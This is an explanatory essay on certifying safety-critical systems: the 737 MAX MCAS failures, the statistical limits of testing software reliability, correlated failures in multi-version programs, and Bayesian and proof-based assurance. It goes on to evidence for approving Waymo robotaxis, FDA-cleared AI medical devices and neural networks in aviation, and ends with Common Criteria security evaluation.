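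On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive reminding pilots to use the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. The directive did not name MCAS, though Boeing described the system to airlines three days later. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 fatal accidents over its lifetime. At the maximum rate allowed for a single catastrophic failure condition, 15 accidents would take about 15 billion flight hours, far more than any type of airliner has flown. The FAA still kept the aircraft in service, expecting the directive to control the risk while Boeing worked on new software.

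On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, its left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. This crew switched off the motor, as the directive required, but the aircraft was still out of balance and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. Shortly before the crash, they apparently switched the motor back on and tried to raise the nose. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board.

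Other countries grounded the MAX within days. The FAA, which had issued a directive the previous November, followed on 13 March with an emergency order of prohibition (FAA, *737 MAX RTS Preliminary Summary*, 2021). It lifted the order in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event, and can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column.

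In both crashes, MCAS received a false angle and reacted as Boeing had programmed it to, although the House committee notes that the resulting dives violated one of Boeing's own requirements for the system. No investigator has blamed an arithmetic error in the fault trees or a coding mistake. Boeing's analysis made a wrong assumption about what pilots would do, and that assumption set the severity class, which determined how closely everyone examined the rest of the design. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no breach of the regulations. The committee concluded that the rules needed to change if an aircraft that complied with them could crash twice in less than five months.

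### What changed afterwards

The NTSB found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA, and NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt pointed out that the assumptions behind the certificate differed from what crews experience when many alarms go off at once.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a pilot's command, and how that system can fail. The FAA may not delegate its checks of critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will behave. The law also gives the FAA more control over which company employees may act on its behalf, and bans managers from interfering with their work.

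The 2024 advisory circular implements another part of the Act, which calls for clear records of failure modes and of how quickly pilots would respond to them. Under the circular, manufacturers should check that crews will recognise a warning and have enough time to act, and should consider what happens if they don't. Human factors specialists and pilots should take part, and complex cases may need simulator or flight tests. These checks would probably have exposed the problem with MCAS if someone had run them with all the alarms sounding.

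The FAA still considers it infeasible to quantify the probability of crew error. If a failure is recognisable and dealing with it does not overload the pilots, manufacturers may assume that the crew will respond correctly.

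## Can testing show that software almost never fails?

In 1972 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that he allowed exceptions in the same essay. If a function has a finite set of inputs, for instance, someone can test them all. A computer that runs a billion tests a second can try every 32-bit number in about four seconds. But trying every pair of such numbers would take nearly 600 years, and flight software takes many more inputs than two.

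Testing a program on one input may reveal nothing about how it handles the next, unlike a load test on an aircraft's wing. Suppose a program averages two whole numbers by adding them and halving the total, which it stores in the usual 32 bits. It works for every total up to 2,147,483,647. When the total is one higher, the stored value becomes −2,147,483,648, and the program gives the average of two positive numbers as about minus one billion. Java's standard library contained a bug of this kind for about nine years before it broke somebody's program.

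Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than because some identifiable stress becomes too great. Engineers can build a bridge to carry twice the expected traffic, but nobody knows what the equivalent margin would be for most programs. Testers can still support a claim about the failure rate by running a program on inputs drawn at random from its operational profile, but the number of inputs they can test limits how low a rate they can show.

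### A hundred thousand years of testing

Two NASA researchers worked out the answer for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993). In their model, a program gives either a right or a wrong answer to each input, and chance comes in because nobody knows which inputs will arrive. If each input has a probability p of causing a failure and the program handles K inputs an hour, the probability of at least one failure in t hours is

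1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

Suppose the software's probability of failing during a ten-hour flight must be at most 10^-9. At ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 inputs per flight, so p, the probability of failure on each input, can be no higher than about 2.8 × 10^-15.

Testers could run n copies of the system until they had seen r failures. If μ is the mean time to failure of one copy, the expected length of the test is

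D = μr/n

A system that just meets the requirement has a μ of about 10/10^-9 = 10^10 hours. Even if the testers stop at the first failure, so that r = 1, they would have to wait a very long time:

| Copies on test | Expected time to first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years |
| 10 | 10^9 hours, or 114,000 years |
| 100 | 10^8 hours, or 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 10^6 hours, or 114 years |

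Fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten. A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below a given limit would take three times the average time to one failure at that limit, with no failures during the test. The same calculation gives the distance a driverless car would have to drive to demonstrate its safety.

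### Extrapolating from fixed bugs

Developers normally fix each bug that testing reveals, so they might hope to extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. They fitted a trend in which each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

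Testing brings diminishing returns because testers tend to find the bugs that cause frequent failures first. The remaining bugs are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Any fix may also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence from tests that it hasn't takes another long period of testing.

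Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems. The number of inputs matters more than the number of hours, so a system that receives few inputs in service needs fewer tests. If each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour could meet their requirement after about 32 years of testing, and one that receives one input a month after 16 days. They doubted that this would help much, because flight controls need at least ten inputs a second, slow systems usually do more work on each input, and somebody or something must check every answer. The exception is more useful for protection systems such as reactor shutdown software, which may wait years for a demand. Even for these systems, according to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that software would fail on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands.

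### What a clean record justifies

Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing. To calculate its chance of surviving the next 1,000, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayes' theorem, which combines an assessor's beliefs before a test with the result. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a probability of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

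of running for another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 1 in 2. The chance of another million is only about 1 in 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion clean hours in the future, the program must already have a billion behind it.

They admit that complete ignorance is unrealistic, because assessors usually know something about how developers built the program. So they ask what an assessor would need to believe before testing to conclude, after only 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a program has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their examples the assessor had already put the chance at 46% before testing, and in another at 49.9%, so nearly all the final confidence came from the prior belief.

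A good record with similar software could justify a strong prior belief, but the record would have to be long. If a company has used the same method on n projects and all of them succeeded, the chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again starting from ignorance. After eight successes in eight projects, that chance is 90%. The formula assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and that somebody knows the earlier products were as reliable as required.

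Software can be extremely reliable even when nobody can show this in advance. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. Littlewood and Strigini complained that aviation regulators demanded a very low failure probability and, since nobody could prove that software met it, accepted "some other, insufficient method of certification". They were writing about predecessors of DO-178C, which also assigns no failure rate to software.

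Many engineers later cited Littlewood and Strigini's work as showing that nobody can demonstrate a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a review of the debate, Littlewood and Strigini deny ever setting such a limit. How low a failure probability testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget. Faster computers have made much longer tests possible. A million simulated copies of Butler and Finelli's system, running in parallel, would reach the expected first failure in about 14 months.

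But as tests get longer, doubts about the tests themselves begin to matter more, including whether the equipment reproduces real conditions and whether the oracle recognises every failure. Suppose an assessor thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that a program has a fault which the oracle cannot detect and which causes a failure on 1 demand in 100. That doubt alone adds

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 10^-5

to the probability of failure on the next demand, and no number of clean tests will reduce it. Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a protection system that would fail on no more than 1 in 10 million demands. For a reactor proposed later, the figure was 1 in a billion.

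### Programs that fail together

Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by combining parts that fail independently. Some software engineers hoped to do the same by having several teams write programs from one specification and letting the programs vote. Suppose there are three versions, each of which fails on one run in a million, and the system runs them once a second. If they fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together at some point in an hour is about

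3 × (10^-6)² × 3,600 ≈ 10^-8

If they don't, it could be anything up to about 1 in 100, as Butler and Finelli point out.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson accepted it. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and checked the outputs against those of a heavily tested 28th program.

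Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight of the programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically sound but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for either mistake.

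Programs can fail together even if their authors share no misconceptions, because some inputs are harder than others. Imagine that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each program fails on a random tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000, so independence would predict that two programs fail together on 1 in a million. In fact they fail together on

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000

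which is a hundred times as often.

The computer scientist Algirdas Avizienis, a leading supporter of the voting method, and some of his former students objected that casual student programming had produced the result and that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that Knight and Leveson's programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, at least where failure rates had been published. A NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one Avizienis recommended, also found that failures were not independent. The reply is convincing on that narrow point, but it doesn't show that voting is useless, which Knight and Leveson never claimed. In their experiment, groups of three programs failed on average about one-seventeenth as often as single programs.

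Shape of Code describes a 2026 study in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the exercise with AI coding agents. Agents from five vendors wrote 69 programs from the same specification, 23 each in Pascal, Rust and Python, and 48 passed the acceptance test. If the Pascal programs had failed independently of one another, the expected number of inputs on which two or more failed would have been 6. The actual number was 426. The results for Rust were almost identical, and for Python the expected number was 57 and the actual number was 424.

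Butler and Finelli explain why a team can't use testing to show that its own versions are an exception when failure rates are very low. If joint failures happen once in 10 million hours, the team could test for 100 years and probably not see one.

### Fixing faults in service

Avionics software has been much more reliable than testing alone could show. Bishop (2013), in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, supposes that tests have shown only that each of an airliner's 100 critical systems fails dangerously less than once in 10,000 hours. The world's airliners fly 50 million hours a year, so that failure rate would allow 500,000 fatal accidents annually. Airliners actually had about 40 accidents a year from all causes.

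Bishop argues that software needn't be ultra-reliable when it enters service, because developers can remove a fault for good once it has shown itself. Let p_fix be the probability that they successfully diagnose and repair a fault after any one failure. The fault will then cause 1/p_fix failures on average before it disappears. If p_acc is the probability that a failure leads to an accident and there are N dangerous faults, then

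expected accidents ≤ N × p_acc/p_fix

In Bishop's example, the software has one dangerous fault, 1 failure in 10 leads to a successful fix, and 1 in 1,000 causes an accident. The expected number of accidents over the fleet's whole life is 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. The software's failure rate doesn't affect this result if airlines ground the fleet after each failure while developers attempt a fix. If the aircraft keep flying and each attempt takes three months, the failure rate does matter, but a rate of 1 in 10,000 hours still gives only 0.021 expected accidents. Over 16 million hours of use, that is about 1.3 × 10^-9 per hour, close to the aviation limit. He thinks a year of realistic testing could demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 hours.

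Regulators manage rare harms from drugs in a similar way, with the same drawback that early users bear more of the risk. Bishop acknowledges this and says that regulators don't currently accept such arguments. His calculation for aircraft that keep flying also assumes that a fix never introduces a new fault.

Much also depends on p_acc, which analysts have to estimate before the system enters service. On three 737 MAX flights, false sensor readings repeatedly set off MCAS, and two of the three crashed, far more than 1 in 1,000. The fleet also kept flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Bishop suggests using his argument to support a stronger claim, that the critical code has no dangerous faults. If that claim were wrong, there would still be a 98% chance, in his example, that the software never caused an accident.

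### Programs that may be perfect

An assessor can't be certain that a program has no faults, but can estimate the probability that it has none. Unlike a failure rate, this "probability of perfection" supports the same claim however long the program runs. If there is a 99% chance that a program is perfect, there is at least a 99% chance that it will never fail, even over a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful specification and review are evidence about the probability of perfection, since developers use them to avoid bugs altogether and not to reach a particular failure rate.

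Littlewood and Rushby (2009), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, put the idea to use. At Sizewell B, either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for a believable claim of perfection, and had to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. Let p_A be the probability that the main system fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. A perfect backup never fails. If we assume pessimistically that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does, then

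probability that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

Multiplying the failure probabilities of Knight and Leveson's programs would have been wrong, because when one program failed, the input was probably a hard one and the others were more likely to fail too. But whether the backup has a flaw doesn't depend on which demand arrives, so knowing that it has one doesn't change the probability that the main system will fail on a particular demand.

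If p_A and p_B are both 1 in 1,000, the bound is 1 in a million. But an assessor may be wrong about both for the same reason. For instance, engineers may have misunderstood the plant and written the same mistake into both sets of requirements. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* adds 1 in 100,000 for such shared causes, which it says is the lowest figure the British nuclear industry permits. The total is then about 1.1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from the shared causes.

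Belief in perfection also affects how much an assessor can learn from tests. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) introduced a method now called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

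Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program is perfect and has no opinion about how often it fails if it isn't. The program then passes 3,000 independent tests. The assessor wants to know how likely it is that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. The most pessimistic assumption is that an imperfect program fails just slightly more often than that, which would give it about a 5% chance of passing every test. The assessor's confidence is therefore at least

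0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05) ≈ 99.4%

Now suppose the assessor had been 90% sure only that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. In the worst case, its true failure rate is just above or just below that figure, and no realistic number of tests could show which, so the guaranteed confidence would stay at 90%. Butler and Finelli's arithmetic also still applies. If the claim were 1 failure in a billion demands, even the assessor who believed the program was perfect would gain almost nothing from 3,000 tests, because a program that fails slightly more often than claimed would almost certainly pass them all.

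*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to assessors who doubt that their tests are independent. In the extreme case, all the tests pass or fail together, and a program that fails on 1 in 1,000 demands has a 99.9% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make assessments extremely optimistic.

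### Proof

The strongest evidence that a program is perfect is a mathematical proof that its code does what the specification requires. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what other programs can access. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, and the computer-checked proof took roughly 20 person-years. The proof is mechanistic evidence because it is derived from the code instead of from samples of what the code does, so it covers every possible input, including any that an attacker might search for.

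The original proof assumed that the compiler, the processor and a small amount of low-level code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors, but still assumed that the processor was correct. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, hardware flaws that let one program read another's secret data. A proof that assumes sound hardware can't rule out leaks of that kind.

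Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the model behind a proof may not match the real world. They thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but said no such problems existed yet. seL4 is a good candidate for the first, though it is tiny compared with the software in an airliner. Bishop noted in 2013 that developers had built few systems this way.

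It is also hard to say how much a proof should raise the probability that software is perfect. Someone could estimate this by counting how often proven properties turned out to be false, but Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting those figures.

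## Have learned systems already been approved on their behaviour?

A proof like seL4's needs an exact specification, and nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian in a camera image. Engineers instead train a neural network on examples, without writing the rules it will follow. American regulators have let such networks drive passengers around cities and screen patients for eye disease, largely because they perform well, but aviation authorities have been slower to approve them.

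### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, a rate of 1.09 × 10^-8 per mile. By the rule of three, the cars would need about

3/(1.09 × 10^-8) ≈ 275 million miles

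without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, adds that 10,000 cars would need only six weeks, and so expects widespread use to be "the true test".

This is the best case, and a single death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. If the cars were really 20% safer than human drivers, they would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating any improvement. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the reported human rate. The human death rate also changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

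### Waymo's record

Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's distance, but it doesn't complete their test, for two reasons. First, in January 2025 a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another of them. Waymo was not to blame, but the human death rate also includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Second, the human death rate covers every kind of American road, while Waymo drives mostly on city streets.

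At the 2013 rate, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo has driven, which is too few for a useful comparison. Waymo therefore doesn't report deaths separately and counts them with serious injuries. For more common outcomes it has enough data:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
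| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are approximate because the calculation assumes that the human crash rate is known exactly and that crashes are independent.

The comparison depends heavily on how the human crash rate is calculated. Waymo's own researchers describe their method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). They use police reports and traffic data from the areas where Waymo operates, and give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the "any injury" figure, they also assume that people fail to report 32% of crashes. Without that assumption, the reduction would still be about 74%.

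The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent body that insurers fund, did its own count of Waymo's crashes, including only those that a person would normally report to the police. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than that of human drivers in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. Waymo had 81% fewer injury crashes overall, which is close to the company's own figure. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they don't publish their driverless mileage.

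There is good evidence that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same city streets. That average includes drunk and drowsy drivers, and nobody has the mileage data to compare Waymo with sober, attentive ones. The results also don't cover freeways or heavy snow.

Waymo has tried to address the lack of evidence on deaths by simulating real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. It reports that the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but a set of crashes involving human drivers can't include mistakes that only a machine would make.

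### Faults that the crash rates missed

The United States doesn't certify driverless cars before sale. Manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet federal standards, and states such as California issue permits to operate them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Waymo itself decides whether each new version of its software is ready, using a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

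In August 2025 Waymo released a version of its driving software that predicted other road users' intentions differently. Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, dates the first known case to 22 September, within about a week of the version's wide release. Engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles in November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

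The fix may not have worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 because most of the known violations happened after the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

Another problem appeared after Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in April and May 2026 when Waymo cars entered construction zones. Five happened in Phoenix on one day and seven near San Francisco on another. Waymo suspended freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and resumed service in late June with new software.

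In November three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" (CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped freeway service nationwide. On 19 November it filed a further recall over closed lanes while it was still developing a fix (The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

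None of these incidents on freeways or near school buses led to a reported collision, so they did not affect the crash rates. A car could drive past a stopped school bus a thousand times without hitting anyone, then do it again when a child is crossing. Average crash rates also combine all versions of the software, so a fault that began in August 2025 could hardly show up in a total built up over years. The failures were also not independent, because every car runs similar software.

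Crash totals can mislead in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reported that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year because there were more of them on the road, while crashes per mile have been falling.

### How the FDA clears AI-enabled devices

By mid-2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Some use older and simpler methods, but many recent ones rely on neural networks. Nearly all reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The maker often doesn't need a new clinical trial, and may instead run its software on stored scans and compare the results with experts' readings, or test whether doctors read scans better with its help.

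A device with no equivalent on the market needs stronger evidence. IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a specialist. Michael Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites. It had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and cleared 90.7%. The authorisation covered a particular model of camera and adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease.

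Trials like this are unusual. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices and found that 126 had been tested only on data collected in the past, including all 54 they considered high-risk. Most summaries didn't say whether the maker had tested the device at more than one hospital.

Results from one hospital may not hold at another. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two sources, the Mount Sinai hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Given one patient with pneumonia and one without, the network ranked the patient with pneumonia higher 93% of the time on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 82% of the time on X-rays from hospitals in Indiana. Networks could also tell almost perfectly which source an X-ray came from. About a third of the Mount Sinai patients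 had pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH patients, so a network could score well partly by recognising the source. Nobody would have noticed this from the first test alone. This was a research model that the FDA had not cleared.

Branden Lee and colleagues studied recalls among 950 AI devices authorised up to November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause. Devices with no reported clinical validation had more recalls. Some of the recalls probably had nothing to do with AI.

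Updates are a problem because retraining can make a network get cases wrong that it used to get right. Makers normally have to apply to the FDA again before a significant change. In 2022 Congress let them submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the company will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. For example, the maker of an eye-screening system might plan to retrain it for a second camera and promise to release the new version only if it still detects at least 85% of cases. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make that change without another application. It can't use the plan to start diagnosing a different disease.

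This arrangement is stricter than the one for Waymo, which needs no federal permission to update its cars. But a change control plan can catch only the faults its tests cover. A plan for Waymo's August 2025 release would have caught the school bus fault only if someone had thought to test how long the cars stayed stopped.

### Why neural networks don't fit aviation's software rules

Under DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it. The neural network code that runs on the aircraft is short and does much the same thing whatever the network has learned. It multiplies inputs by stored numbers, adds up the results, often replaces negative totals with zero, and repeats. Developers can trace requirements to that code, but what the network recognises depends on the stored numbers, and no particular number implements a requirement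 such as "detect the runway".

Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise doesn't help either. A single photograph may run every statement and produce both positive and negative totals, so the tests could achieve full coverage even if the network mistook every road for a runway. Reviewers also can't find and remove a behaviour nobody asked for the way they can find and remove unexplained code.

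Engineers can sometimes prove how a small network will behave. Researchers at Stanford trained 45 networks, with 300 internal units each, to replace a large table of collision-avoidance advice for drones. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that some of the networks had certain desired properties for whole ranges of inputs, and found counterexamples to other properties. They could state exactly what the networks should do because the inputs were a few numbers, such as distance and speed, whereas nobody can define exactly which pictures contain a runway.

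The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposes a different kind of development assurance. Developers would define the conditions in which the network will operate, such as weather, lighting and runway types, and show that their training and test data represent those conditions. They would then measure the network's performance on data that was not used in training. In November 2025 EASA published its first formal proposal for AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07, and invited comments until February 2026.

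A joint standard from the European body EUROCAE (ED-324) and the American body SAE International (ARP6983) is meant to supply the detailed process. It was still a draft when EASA published its proposal. The first edition covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. In its 2024 roadmap, the American FAA also treats such networks separately from those that keep learning, and favours starting with lower-risk uses.

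Testing can't show that a neural network meets aviation's failure limits, and the same is true of ordinary software. Designers can instead have conventional software check the network's output and take over if it looks wrong, so that an error by the network alone doesn't cause an accident.

### What made approval possible

IDx-DR does one narrow job, and specialists can agree on whether its answer is right. Driving is much harder to specify, but everyone agrees that an injury crash is a failure, and the police already record how often human drivers have one. Both systems could therefore be held to a standard without anyone explaining how they worked. The standard is weaker for many radiology devices, because performance on old scans doesn't show whether patients end up better off.

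Limits on use also reduced the risk. IDx-DR was authorised for one camera and one group of patients. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and Austin in 2024. Early faults could therefore affect relatively few people, and Waymo gathered evidence in each city before opening in the next. When the cars failed in freeway construction zones, California could ban them from freeways but still allow them on city streets, where their record was much better.

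Aviation can also limit a network to a narrow task and a defined set of conditions, but its safety standard is far stricter. The death rate for human driving that Kalra and Paddock used is about 2.7 × 10^-7 per hour at 25 miles per hour, roughly 270 times the limit for a single catastrophic failure condition in an airliner. Waymo can collect enough miles to compare itself with human drivers, at least on injuries, but an aircraft maker could not fly long enough to show that a network meets the aviation limit.

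## How are products certified against attackers?

Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers because hardly anyone on the road is trying to make a Waymo crash, but a bank card or a door lock has to withstand people searching for a single input that breaks it.

Suppose the program that controls a safe has passed three billion random tests. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1 in a billion random inputs. But if an untested input wrongly opens the safe, a thief who finds it can use it every time and tell others. The thief can also buy an identical safe and take it apart to look for that input. The failure rate depends on the operational profile, meaning how often each input occurs, and an attacker can choose the inputs.

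Certifiers therefore need to show that the product has no exploitable flaw, which is an absence claim. They can almost never prove this, so they claim instead that no attacker of a stated strength could exploit the product. They call that strength attack potential, meaning the expertise, time, equipment and access an evaluator assumes the attacker has. A bank might accept a card that a well-equipped laboratory could break in six months, but not one that an amateur could break in an afternoon.

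### From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

In 1970 a task force under Willis Ware advised the American Department of Defense on protecting secrets in computers that many people shared. Its report recommended that experts acting for the authority responsible for a system should inspect and test it. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace most of the banking industry's security standards back to this report.

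In 1983 the department published criteria for these evaluations, known as the Orange Book after its cover. Ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. A system rated C2 had to require individual logins and record what each user did. For A1, the developers also had to write a mathematical specification of the design and show that it enforced the security policy. The National Security Agency (NSA) carried out the evaluations itself.

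The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) calls the results mixed at best. One panellist said of C2 ratings that "people thought that it meant something, but it didn't."

Several European countries and Canada wrote their own criteria, so a company selling abroad could face several evaluations of one product. The governments merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, which first appeared in 1996 and became an international standard in 1999.

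The Orange Book tied each set of security functions to a fixed amount of evidence, but the Common Criteria separates the two. A protection profile sets out the threats and security requirements for a type of product, such as a smart card, without describing any particular design. The manufacturer then writes a security target, which specifies which parts of its product the evaluators will examine, what those parts must do and what the evaluators may assume about their surroundings. For example, sec-certs, a database of certified products, lists an Infineon chip, certified until June 2030, that conforms to a 2014 protection profile for security chips.

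The amount of evidence depends on the evaluation assurance level (EAL):

| Level | Main design evidence | Attacker the product must resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Basic description of the interfaces | Basic |
| EAL2 | Outline of the main subsystems | Basic |
| EAL3 | More detailed design of the subsystems | Basic |
| EAL4 | Description of each module, and source code | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5 | Design in a semiformal notation, well-structured code | Moderate |
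| EAL6 | Mathematical model of the security policy, all code linked to the design | High |
| EAL7 | Mathematical specification and high-level design, with proof that they agree | High |

Evaluators test the product at every level, but at higher levels they increasingly rely on mechanistic evidence. Even EAL7 doesn't require a proof about the code itself, such as the one for seL4. A plus sign, as in EAL5+, means the product also meets a requirement beyond those of its level, often resistance to attackers with high attack potential.

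Customers can learn little from a high EAL without the security target, because a manufacturer can get that level for a narrow set of functions and leave the part that customers most need to trust out of the evaluation.

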